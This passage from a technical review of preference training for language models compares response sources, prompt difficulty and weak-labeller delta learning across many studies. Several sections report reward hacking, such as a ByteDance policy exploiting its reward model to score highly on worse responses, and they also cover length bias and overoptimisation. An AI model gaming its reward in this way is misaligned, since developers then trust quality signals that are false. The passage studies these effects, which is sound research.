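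Zephyr needed to train on the collection's responses first. Sun and colleagues suggest that a weak policy benefits from varied responses because it rarely produces good ones itself, while a stronger policy benefits more from high-quality ones. They tested this by training Zephyr on pairs of responses from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which were better but less varied than the collection's. At the start, the Llama pairs added 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the collection's pairs. After a round of training on the collection, the Llama pairs added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more of the collection's pairs and 12.5 for pairs of Zephyr's own responses.

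Sun and colleagues also propose a way to choose between the policy's responses and the collection's without training on both. The labeller compares the two sources, and the developer trains on whichever wins more often. With DPO, this rule picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases across five policies, although some of the differences were less than a point. The advantage of on-policy responses also depended on the training method. Llama's best second-round gain with DPO came from switching from the collection's responses to its own, but with SLiC the same switch cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

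*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared sources of responses for two released models that had already had preference training. It used UltraFeedback prompts and a reward model called ArmoRM. The off-policy responses came from Qwen2.5 72B, a much larger model. The paper also tested a mixture in which Qwen wrote the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a response and the policy wrote the rest.

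| Responses | Llama 3 8B: AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B: Arena-Hard | Gemma 2 9B: AlpacaEval 2 | Gemma 2 9B: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.6 | 21.2 | 47.9 | 41.1 |
| From Qwen | 46.9 | 35.1 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
| The policy's own | 48.1 | 35.2 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| Started by Qwen, finished by the policy | 50.6 | 37.9 | 71.9 | 60.8 |

ArmoRM scored Qwen's responses higher than the policy's own, but training on Qwen's responses produced slightly worse policies. An SFT-only Mistral model, however, did much better with Qwen's responses. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this to the distance between Qwen's text and what the policy would write itself, which matters more for a model that has had thorough preference training.

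The mixture can lead a policy to produce responses that it could already write but seldom does. The policy refused when asked to describe an event, but when the response began with "A few years ago", it described one in detail. With Gemma, prefixes of two to eight tokens raised the average ArmoRM score from 0.147 to 0.150, close to the 0.151 of Qwen's full responses. The resulting text was nearly as probable under the policy as its own responses. Part of the mixture's advantage may come from tuning, because the researchers searched for the best learning rate and prefix length for it but used recommended settings for the on-policy runs.

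A weaker model's responses can also be poor training data. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, EuroLLM 9B gained at most 1.7 points from training on a three-billion-parameter model's responses and much more from training on its own.

Some of the unused information may be in the old pairs, because DPO ignores the size of the score gap. In *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) put the scores into the prompts. From a pair with scores of 9 and 8, they made two training examples. In one, the prompt asks for a score of 9 and the response that scored 9 is marked as chosen. In the other, the prompt asks for a score of 8 and the response that scored 8 is marked as chosen. When the trained model is used, the prompt asks for a score of 10. They report that a further round of DPO on such data significantly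 improved policies already trained with DPO, without new responses or labels.

Gains from new responses should nevertheless shrink as a policy approaches what its labeller favours. Kim and colleagues prove this for a simple model in which a response is a single number and the labels favour numbers close to a target. If the starting policy's responses have variance $\sigma_0^2$, then after $t$ exact rounds of DPO the distance between the policy's average response and the target is

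$$\frac{\beta}{\beta+2t\sigma_0^2}$$

of what it was at the start. With $\beta=2\sigma_0^2$, the first round halves the distance, the second cuts it to a third and the third to a quarter.

Their experiment with the Tülu SFT model and a fixed Skywork reward model only loosely fits this. In the first round, they replaced the chosen responses in UltraFeedback with the best of the policy's own samples. The result beat ordinary DPO in 52.7% of comparisons. They then sampled again from the improved policy and trained it further, and it beat the first-round version in 52.1%. The two gains are about the same size, and both are small. The final policy beat ordinary DPO in 58.6% of comparisons.

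The slowdown was clearer when Shi, Huang and colleagues ran three rounds of DPO with a frozen reward model. None of these studies trained a policy until best-of-n sampling added almost nothing and then compared sources of new pairs, so a policy at its ceiling remains untested.

### How apparent gains can mislead

Most of these results come from benchmarks judged by a language model, and that model may share the labeller's preferences. GPT-4 supplied the original labels in UltraFeedback, and versions of GPT-4 judge AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. A policy trained on those labels could win more often partly because it has learned GPT-4's preferences. Sun, Pan and Wang and their colleagues used other labellers, which reduces this risk but does not remove it, since different models can share biases. Wang, Li and colleagues used the same judge for both of their benchmarks, so the agreement between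 the two is weaker support than it looks.

Response length can also distort these comparisons. After two rounds of training on its own responses, Sun and colleagues' Llama policy wrote responses that were 29% longer on average. It won 50.6% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, but only 44.5% after correcting for length. Most of the gain remained after the correction.

Matrenok and colleagues found that ArmoRM, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, still favoured longer responses when these differed from its training data. They therefore also reported scores with the effect of length removed. Policies trained on preference labels derived from ArmoRM's scores showed a clear length bias, much stronger than that of policies trained on the scores themselves. SimPO, one of the preference methods, produced shorter responses than DPO on average, but the rewards implied by its policy still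 rose with length, so average length alone would not have revealed the bias.

A gain on one benchmark can also come at the expense of other abilities, which Matrenok and colleagues give as a reason for starting from SFT models. Developers tune released models such as Llama 3 8B Instruct to balance many benchmarks, so a higher AlpacaEval 2 score after training on a narrow set of chat data does not show where the model has become worse. This problem applies directly to the results of Sun and colleagues and, to a lesser extent, to those of Wang, Li and colleagues, who tested only conversation. The strongest evidence that new responses help an already tuned policy therefore does not show whether the policy improved overall.

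Other results do show such losses. In one of Wang, Li and colleagues' comparisons, a variant of DPO used four of Llama's own responses and one of Qwen's for each prompt. The policy's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 22.6 to 36.1, but its Arena-Hard score fell from 21.2 to 16.4. When Pan and colleagues trained their SFT model on the lowest-quality chosen responses from Open Assistant 2, its AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 2.5 points but its IFEval score fell by 7.8. The 10% of on-policy responses added 4.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.4 on school mathematics but lowered the TruthfulQA score by 1.9.

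## Experiments with harder and better-matched prompts

Most of the experiments on responses used broad public collections of prompts. A policy that already scores highly on most of the prompts in such a collection may still do badly on some, and those may be the ones that matter in use. Developers can therefore keep the reward model and have the policy generate the responses, but train on complex tasks like those the policy will be used for.

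### What a high average can hide

Suppose that 90% of the training prompts are easy, and the policy answers them well 99% of the time. The other 10% are hard, and it answers them well 30% of the time. The reward model gives 1 to good responses and 0 to bad ones, and we assume for now that it makes no mistakes. The average reward is then about 0.92, close to the maximum of 1.

GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if all the responses to it get the same reward. With eight responses per prompt, the rewards differ on 8% of the easy prompts, 94% of the hard ones, and 16% of those in a random batch. A batch of hard prompts therefore gives GRPO nearly six times as many prompts to learn from as a random batch, for the same amount of sampling.

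If training raises the success rate on hard prompts from 30% to 60%, the average reward rises only from 0.92 to 0.95. A developer watching the average might conclude that training has levelled off. But if half the prompts in use are hard, the average reward on those prompts and the easy ones together rises from about 0.65 to 0.80.

The hard prompts help because the policy sometimes succeeds on them. If it succeeded only 1% of the time, the hard prompts would be as uninformative as the easy ones. Both extremes are common. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small Qwen3 policy on mathematics problems, and 57% of the groups of eight answers were either all right or all wrong.

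Raw scores are not comparable between prompts, so a developer looking for hard ones can instead measure how much best-of-n adds on each prompt.

### Prompts from the same source as the test

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared training an SFT version of Llama 3 8B on prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, with training it on synthetic prompts. In both cases the policy wrote the responses, and a 340-billion-parameter reward model labelled them for DPO. The tests used the same reward model as the true reward, so the labels were correct by definition.

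| Training prompts | LMSYS test: mean reward | LMSYS test: win rate over SFT | AlpacaEval: mean reward | AlpacaEval: win rate over SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 5.284 | 50% | 5.383 | 50% |
| LMSYS | 5.503 | 70.5% | 5.600 | 71.6% |
| Synthetic | 5.487 | 67.3% | 5.635 | 73.3% |

In-distribution prompts did better on the LMSYS test, but the synthetic ones achieved 93% of the gain in mean reward. On AlpacaEval, which neither set was meant to match, the synthetic prompts did slightly better. The researchers chose their settings and checkpoints on LMSYS prompts, which may have favoured the LMSYS training set a little.

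This policy was far from its ceiling. Two more rounds of DPO with the same reward model, using new LMSYS prompts and new responses, raised the win rate on the LMSYS test to 83.0%. Matching might matter more for a policy that has already made the gains that any reasonable set of prompts would bring, but the experiment doesn't test that.

### Prompts on which the policy scores low

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of targeted prompts. The ByteDance team trained a policy of about 25 billion parameters with PPO. When they added five million new prompts, including mathematics, coding and creative writing, to their initial one million, the average test score stayed at 37.7.

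Their reward model compared each response with a reference, which was either a known correct answer or the best of several SFT responses. A score of 0.5 meant the two were equally good, and about 90% of the new prompts scored higher. But when the researchers read the high-scoring responses, they found that many were worse than their references. The higher the score, the more often the policy had exploited the reward model.

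Shen and colleagues then kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, after adjusting for differences between subjects. They added these to the original million and trained again. For the first 2,000 steps, the new policy performed about the same as the one trained on the original prompts alone. After that, the policy trained on the original prompts levelled off, while the new one kept improving until step 4,000. The same selected prompts raised a 150-billion-parameter policy's score on a harder test from 34.0 to 35.1. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%.

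The low-scoring prompts may have helped because the policy had more to learn from them, or because the reward model was more reliable on them. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) supports the second explanation, reporting that very high rewards can fail to reflect quality and that optimisation is more stable where rewards are low.

In the small example, two random responses to an easy prompt differ in quality only 2% of the time. A reward model with finely graded scores will still rank the other 98% of pairs, perhaps by length or style, and the policy will learn those preferences. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why adding more of the easy, high-scoring prompts made the results worse.

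The ByteDance experiment shows that better-chosen prompts can raise the level at which a policy stops improving. It doesn't show that they can make a policy improve again once it has stopped, because the researchers ran the training again with different prompts. Known answers and automatic checks also supplied part of the reward.

### Hard pairs are not the same as hard prompts

Two good answers to a simple question can be difficult to rank. Researchers who select data for DPO usually measure the difficulty of the pair, and their results conflict.

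*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* favours hard pairs. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) take a policy already trained with DPO and compute the gap between the rewards it implies for the chosen and rejected responses. The size of a DPO update is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{gap})$, which is 0.5 when the gap is zero and 0.05 when it is 3. They keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps, including negative ones, where the implied reward is higher for the rejected response. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for a different policy, the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, after DPO.

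| Preference data | All pairs | Random 10% | Hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Skywork | 18.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 18.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% |

Much of this result isn't due to difficulty. A random tenth of the pairs came within 1.3 points of the full set and beat it on Skywork, so most of the data was redundant for this purpose. Choosing the hardest pairs instead added about one point. But when Qi and colleagues used the Skywork pairs to train reward models, accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench fell from 83.5% with all the pairs to 61.4% with the hardest tenth and 63.4% with a random tenth.

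*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends leaving out the hardest pairs, as measured by their DPO loss when held out from training. That loss is $-\log\sigma(\text{gap})$, so both methods rank pairs by the same kind of gap but keep opposite ends of the ranking. On UltraFeedback, training on the easiest half raised the length-corrected win rate from 15.1% to 27.1% for a Mistral policy, and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama 3 8B.

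They attribute the harm to the policy's limited capacity. When they trained Qwen2.5 models on pairs in order of difficulty, the best share of the data to use rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. They also argue that wrong labels aren't the cause, because reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs didn't help. But if, say, 40% of those labels were wrong, reversing them all would make 60% wrong. Correcting individual labels with the reward model ArmoRM is a better test, and it added less than a point. That result isn't decisive, since ArmoRM may also misjudge close pairs.

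When Qi and colleagues tested this method on UltraFeedback, it did worse than random selection. But they kept only 10% of the pairs. Gao, Li and colleagues kept 50%, and warn that using only the very easiest examples also hurts. This difference explains part of the conflict, but not why the hardest pairs helped in one study and hurt in the other. The studies also used different selecting models and starting policies, and either could be responsible. Both studies trained SFT models, which had much more to learn than a policy near its ceiling.

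### Problems the policy almost always solves

Using problems with known answers avoids faulty labels. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) started with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that averaged 82.6% on the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set. They sampled 128 solutions to each problem and selected the 2,147 that the model solved between 121 and 127 times. When the model solves a problem 124 times in 128, about 60% of groups of 16 solutions are entirely correct, and the model learns nothing from those groups.

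For each of these problems, the researchers cut off one wrong solution at a point from which the model still reached the right answer about half the time. They then trained the model to continue from there. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Training problems | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 40.6% |
| The whole MATH training set | 40.9% |
| Problems solved 121 to 127 times | 40.7% |
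| The same problems, restarted from wrong partial solutions | 44.5% |
| New problems that the model solved about half the time | 44.0% |

The last row shows a direct test of harder prompts, with encouraging results. After ordinary training stalled, training on the same number of new, harder problems from another collection added 3.4 points. Restarting from wrong partial solutions did slightly better without any new problems. Yet training on the MATH problems that the model solved 120 times or fewer raised the average only to 41.7%. The researchers suggest that many of these problems soon became easy as training continued.

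Progress stopped again after 600 steps of training on the same partial solutions, so the researchers collected new mistakes from the improved model and trained on those for another 600 steps. The average rose to 45.0%, passing the earlier plateau, but a half-point gain between the best checkpoints of two runs is weak evidence that further rounds would keep working.

The method also changed how the model handled partial solutions. Starting from the first 30% of a wrong solution lowered its accuracy by 6.5 points, compared with 12.0 for the original model. But starting from the first 30% of a correct solution also helped it less, raising accuracy by 12.1 points compared with 20.0. It had apparently learned to rely less on earlier steps, whether or not they were correct.

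These experiments covered one small model and one subject, and used a program to check the answers. If a learned reward model replaced the program, the policy might learn to make a failed solution look convincing instead of correcting it.

### Reward models on hard prompts

Reward models are more likely to make mistakes on difficult material. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) examined a sample of errors from a 27-billion-parameter reward model. Most involved responses that were too complex for the model or required expert knowledge to judge.

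*OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Their accuracy was about 90% on the full benchmark but fell by 20 to 43 percentage points on a set of difficult cases. The best judge scored 69.7% on that set, about the same as a judge that always answered "failed" would have scored, because 70% of the attempts in it had failed.

*Fixing the Broken Compass* (2025) compared two ways of choosing among a model's answers to mathematics questions. On easy questions, picking the answer that a reward model scored highest did worse than picking the most common answer, but on hard questions it did better. The most common answer is usually right on easy questions and often wrong on hard ones, so even a mediocre reward model can do better on hard ones. The result therefore doesn't show that the reward model judged hard questions more accurately than easy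 ones.

Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy on 5,584 MATH problems with a learned reward that estimates the probability that an answer is correct, without access to the answer key. The policy's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% reached with the answer key. Each result comes from a single run, and Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the learned reward.

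They then trained on only the 1,758 problems that the policy had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The policy reached 74.1% with the learned reward plus partial credit for correct steps, and 75.3% with the answer key. The difference could be due to chance, but the learned reward was clearly less accurate on these problems. On average, it estimated a 28% chance that an answer was correct, but only 17% were. Correct answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a difference about a third as large as the answer key gives.

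Hard prompts can be worth using even when the reward model is quite inaccurate on them. In the small example, two random responses differ in quality 2% of the time on an easy prompt and 42% of the time on a hard one. If the reward model misranks 10% of the differing pairs on easy prompts, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 1.6 per hundred pairs sampled. If it misranks 40% on hard prompts, the margin is still 8.4 per hundred. Hard prompts remain the better source of labels until the reward model misranks about 48% of their differing pairs.

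This calculation assumes scattered errors, which do less harm than errors a policy can learn to exploit. Hard prompts give the policy more chances to find exploitable errors because it fails more often on those prompts.

A better reward model may therefore be most useful on hard prompts. In 2024, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reported that better reward models greatly improved PPO's results on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, but made little or no difference on the other tests. Malik and colleagues later found a plateau in an average over many tests, but such an average could hide a gain on one of them.

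### Training one subject at a time

Some developers avoid using a reward model on subjects where it is weak. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning in stages. The first stage used a 72-billion-parameter reward model for general preferences. Later stages covered instruction following, mathematics, programming and software repair, mostly with automatic checks.

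In the first stage they used only prompts from the reward model's own training data, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. They also left out mathematics and competitive programming prompts. In an early experiment, including mathematics prompts had lowered the score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition by 2%. The table gives some of the results for the larger model.

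| Test | After SFT | After the reward model stage | After all stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 63.1 | 72.3 | 74.6 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 81.1 | 81.8 | 83.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 34.5 | 38.8 | 43.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 68.6 | 56.2 | 81.9 |

Most of the gain in programming came from a stage without programming prompts. The researchers attribute the gain to shorter and less repetitive responses, a change that carries over between subjects. Prompts therefore don't have to match the test to improve results on it.

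The fall on IFEval shows that matched prompts can also do harm. The researchers attribute it to the similarity between the test prompts and those used in the reward model stage. The reward model gave higher scores to qualities that people like in a response, which can conflict with strict instructions such as a word limit. The policy was therefore trained on prompts like those in the test, but with a reward unsuited to them. The later instruction-following stage used rules to check such limits, and the final score was well above the starting one.

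It is less clear which subject should come first. Wang, Lee and colleagues began with general preferences, and got much worse results when they put instruction following before them. Shen and colleagues trained their policy on coding and then mathematics before the general prompts. Their smaller policy passed the baseline's plateau in coding within 1,000 steps, but for the larger one this order added only 0.3 points overall to the gain from prompt selection. Both groups used automatic checks or known answers for mathematics and coding, which may matter more than the order.

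### When targeting should help

A developer can check most of the conditions for targeting before paying for a full training run.

| Condition | How to check it | Evidence from training |
|---|---|---|
| The policy answers the prompts well on some attempts and badly on others | Compare several responses to each prompt | Clear gains on mathematics with known answers, for one small model |
| The labeller usually ranks those responses correctly | Have experts rank a sample | A learned reward still helped on hard mathematics, in one run |
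| The reward measures what matters in use | Test abilities that the reward might neglect | The fall on IFEval shows the harm when it doesn't |
| The prompts resemble those in use | Compare them with real requests | A small advantage, for a policy far from its ceiling |
| The policy has the capacity to learn from them | Try several levels of difficulty | Conflicting results, based on hard pairs |

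No experiment here tested these conditions together on a policy at its score ceiling. Such a test would start with a policy for which best-of-n adds almost nothing on ordinary prompts. One copy would train further on hard, relevant prompts and another on an equal number of ordinary prompts, both with the original reward model. People or a program, not the reward model, would have to judge the results.

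## Experiments with labellers weaker than the student

In most experiments so far, the labels or the responses came from a model at least as strong as the student. A developer whose student is already among the best models may have no stronger model to supply them. A student can average out a weak labeller's scattered errors, as the chess models did. It may also be able to learn from the difference between two responses that are both worse than its own.

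### Learning from the difference between two weak models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested whether such differences are enough. They started with UltraFeedback and removed every response from a model rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Training two Llama models to imitate the remaining chosen responses lowered their average scores over eight tests, from 57.8 to 54.0 for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 63.9 to 56.1 for the 8-billion one. DPO on the same pairs instead raised the averages to 59.0 and 64.5.

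A simpler test measured quality by the number of bold headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct was trained on responses with a fixed number of headings, and the headings it then produced were counted.

| Training | Average number of headings |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
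| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three headings moved its output towards three headings. Training it to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two taught it to favour more headings in general, and it ended up making nearly every word a heading. Reversing the pairs reduced the number of headings, and pairs with equal numbers had almost no effect, so the increase came from the difference within the pairs.

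The researchers then tested general quality. The student, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, answered 50,000 prompts, and they used its answers as the chosen responses so that none would be better than it could write. The rejected responses came from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. DPO on these pairs raised the student's average score from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2, and training the student to imitate its own answers lowered it to 62.7. The 0.4-point gain could be partly chance, but the 1.1-point difference between the two orderings is more convincing.

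The gains were much larger for the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B. Its developers had trained it further on pairs of responses from many models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and had paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to label the pairs. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took the responses from two small models of different sizes in the same family. They used no judge and always marked the larger model's response as better. The table gives averages over eleven tests.

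| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Tülu's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own data, labelled by GPT-4o | Many models, most of them larger | 63.0 |

The best result, 63.4, came with Qwen 2.5 3B, which was about as good as Tülu overall and far better at mathematics (63.1 on MATH, compared with Tülu's 31.2), so Tülu may have learned partly from better examples. The results with Qwen 2.5 1.5B are clearer evidence that a student can pass the level of its data. That model scored below Tülu on nine of the eleven tests, and Tülu still improved on eight of those nine. With the Llama pairs, Tülu's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76.0% to 81.5%, although the model that wrote the chosen responses scored only 75.7%.

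### How large the difference has to be

Geng and colleagues also trained Tülu on all 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5. Tülu's gains grew with the gap between the paired models' average ratings until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off.

Tülu got worse when the chosen responses came from a 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 32-billion or 14-billion model. In both cases, training made the chosen responses less probable as well as the rejected ones. The researchers suspect that both responses were so much better than Tülu's own that training it to avoid the rejected ones suppressed good behaviour.

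Using a better model to write the chosen responses helped until that model was about as good as the student, Tülu, but added little beyond that. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues, who used the same starting model and found that better chosen responses brought most of the gain. Their low-quality responses may have been below Tülu's level, and they relied heavily on AlpacaEval 2, where a strong model's style may matter more than it does on tests of knowledge or mathematics.

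Very different pairs took Tülu to about the same level, so the plateau may be the limit of what one round of preference training can do for this student. Malik and colleagues saw a similar plateau when they trained the same model with PPO. The Llama models, which had already had preference training, gained only 0.4 to 1.2 points from delta learning. Those experiments used different data and tests, but smaller gains would be expected if the Llama models were already closer to their ceiling.

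### A theorem about two weak teachers

Geng and colleagues prove that learning from differences can work in a simple classification problem. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Its correct label is 1 if the weighted sum $\langle\theta^*,x\rangle$ is positive and 0 otherwise, where $\theta^*$ is the list of correct weights, scaled to length 1. A model with weights $\theta$ mislabels a fraction $\varphi/\pi$ of inputs, where $\varphi$ is the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$.

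Two teachers label every input. Training makes the student more likely to give the better teacher's label and less likely to give the worse teacher's. Where the teachers agree, the two effects cancel. Averaged over all inputs, each step moves the student's weights in the direction $v=\theta_c-\theta_r$, where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the better and worse teachers' weights, each scaled to length 1.

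Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles that the student and the two teachers make with $\theta^*$, so that a higher cosine means higher accuracy. If the student's weights $\theta_0$ also have length 1, its cosine at first changes at the rate

$$\langle v,\theta^*\rangle-\alpha_0\langle v,\theta_0\rangle$$

Now split $v$ and $\theta_0$ into a part along $\theta^*$ and a part perpendicular to it. Call the perpendicular parts $v_\perp$ and $\theta_\perp$. Since $\langle v,\theta^*\rangle=\alpha_c-\alpha_r$, the rate becomes

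$$\kappa=(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\langle\theta_\perp,v_\perp\rangle$$

The theorem requires $\kappa$ to be positive. The left-hand term is the useful signal, which grows with the difference between the teachers and shrinks as the student approaches perfection. The right-hand term measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors overlaps with the student's errors. Neither teacher has to be better than the student. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap is usually small if the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's.

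Geng and colleagues consider a student that is 80% accurate and two teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate. They calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve the student. The useful signal is about 0.096, while the overlap term is typically only about 0.013 in size at 2,000 dimensions.

But the possible gain in this example is tiny. If the overlap is zero, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. Training beyond that point makes it worse, because its weights turn towards $v$, and a model with weights $v$ is only 57% accurate. The theorem explains how two weak teachers can improve a better student and why training has to stop early, but it doesn't explain a gain as large as Tülu's six points.

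Real language models have learned from much the same text, so their errors are probably related. In the example, the useful signal disappears if $v_\perp$ and $\theta_\perp$ have a cosine of just 0.16. A student that already writes too much, for instance, may get worse if the better teacher is also the wordier one.

### Which ceiling the student passed

Tülu was able to surpass the level of the responses in its training data because the label, which always favoured the larger model's response, was right on average. GPT-4o agreed with that label on 80.5% of the pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B. Using GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average score of 62.9, about the same as the 63.4 reached without a judge.

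A biased reward model sets a different kind of quality ceiling, because its labels are wrong in a consistent direction. Delta learning amplifies whatever distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones. If a reward model that overrated headings had labelled the pairs in the headings test, the jump from 5.9 to 81.1 would have been an extreme case of overoptimisation.

Tülu also had no earlier preference training, so the size rule was a new source of labels. The experiments therefore don't show how much a policy that had already learned a labeller's preferences would gain from more of that labeller's pairs.

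### Delta learning in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports the use of delta learning to train the open Olmo 3 models. For the seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, imitating responses from Qwen3 32B lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5. Pairing the same responses with much worse ones from Qwen3 0.6B and training with DPO raised the average to 72.9. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a newsletter post by one of the models' developers, the recipe for SmolLM 3 was very similar.

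This is encouraging for a developer whose model no longer gains from imitation, but it does not show a student exceeding the level of its data. Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 on the same tests, well above the student. The gain was also uneven, with accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition rising from 58.8% to 66.3% while the score on IFEval fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

For the version that answers without long reasoning, the developers compared the size rule with labels from a GPT model. These are averages over nine tests:

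| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 51.9 |
| Older data from OLMo 2, labelled by a GPT model | 55.5 |
| Newer responses and a newer GPT judge | 55.4 |
| The same, always including responses from weak models | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response always rejected | 57.4 |
| Size rule only | 57.6 |
| Size rule and GPT labels combined | 60.4 |

Updating the judge and the models that wrote the responses did not improve results over the older data. The developers think this was because nearly all the new responses were good, which left too little difference within each pair. Making the rejected responses worse helped, even though the chosen ones were no better. Combining the two kinds of label worked best, perhaps because their errors differed, although the combined data also contained different pairs.

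The size rule tended to favour longer responses, because larger models tend to write more. The developers therefore limited the difference in length to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn pairs. Scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs.

Other side effects were harder to anticipate. Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, reports that preference training made the model worse at handling harmful requests and more willing to write fan fiction about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. DPO can pick up any pattern that separates chosen from rejected responses, so it can change behaviours that developers would not think to test.

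### When model size predicts style

If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, any difference between their styles predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well. Let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be the shares of the two models' responses that have some feature, such as bullet points. A rule that looks only at this feature, and guesses when it doesn't distinguish the responses, picks the chosen one with probability

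$$\frac12+\frac12|p_c-p_r|$$

Suppose one model writes all the chosen responses and uses bullet points in 80% of them, while another writes all the rejected responses and uses them in 30%. A rule that picks the response with bullet points, and guesses when both or neither have them, is right 75% of the time. Adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this. When many models write the responses and a judge labels them, each model's responses are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so a model's style is less useful for predicting the label.

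Curci and colleagues took the preference prompts for OLMo 2 1B and replaced the original responses with ones from a single pair of models. They repeated this with several pairs, including the one behind Olmo 3's reasoning data, in which Qwen3 32B's responses are preferred over Qwen3 0.6B's. The original data, which used many models and a judge, raised the OLMo student's average over four tests by 4.80 points, while the single-pair data lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Yet the students learned to predict the single-pair labels better. During training, their implied rewards ranked the single-pair responses correctly more often than the original ones, by about 27 percentage points on average across the students.

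Length was an obvious clue for some pairs. The chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, compared with 55% in the original data. The OLMo pairs had no such bias but still gave poor results. Curci and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier on formatting alone, such as bold text and hash signs, using answers to school mathematics problems. It ranked a chosen answer above a rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another.

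They then had nine models write the responses, still without a judge, and used the models' scores on standard tests to decide which response was better. Three of four students improved more than they had on average with a single pair, with Gemma 2 2B's gain rising from 0.82 to 2.00 points. The results remained well below those with the original data, so variety recovered only part of the loss. The researchers have not shown how much of the loss comes from style, because the original data also had different responses and a judge, and they did not change style directly.

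These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who used one pair of Qwen models to raise the score of the SFT version of OLMo 2 7B from 50.0 to 55.0, slightly more than the 54.8 reached with judged data. The two studies used different students, model pairs and tests, and it isn't clear which difference matters most.

The size rule is also less reliable for some tasks than others. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked it against known answers. In the roughly one-fifth of pairs where exactly one response was correct, that response came from the larger model 85 to 89% of the time for tasks done by AI agents, but only about 66% of the time for reasoning questions. In one case, pairs from two search models lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a test that requires combining several facts.

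Correct answers may not be the main thing a student learns from such pairs. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on pairs of solutions from a four-billion-parameter model. Its mathematics score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, whether the chosen and rejected solutions were right or wrong. There was a small gain even when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one was right. Part of the benefit must have come from something other than learning which final answers were correct.

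### Weak models as labellers

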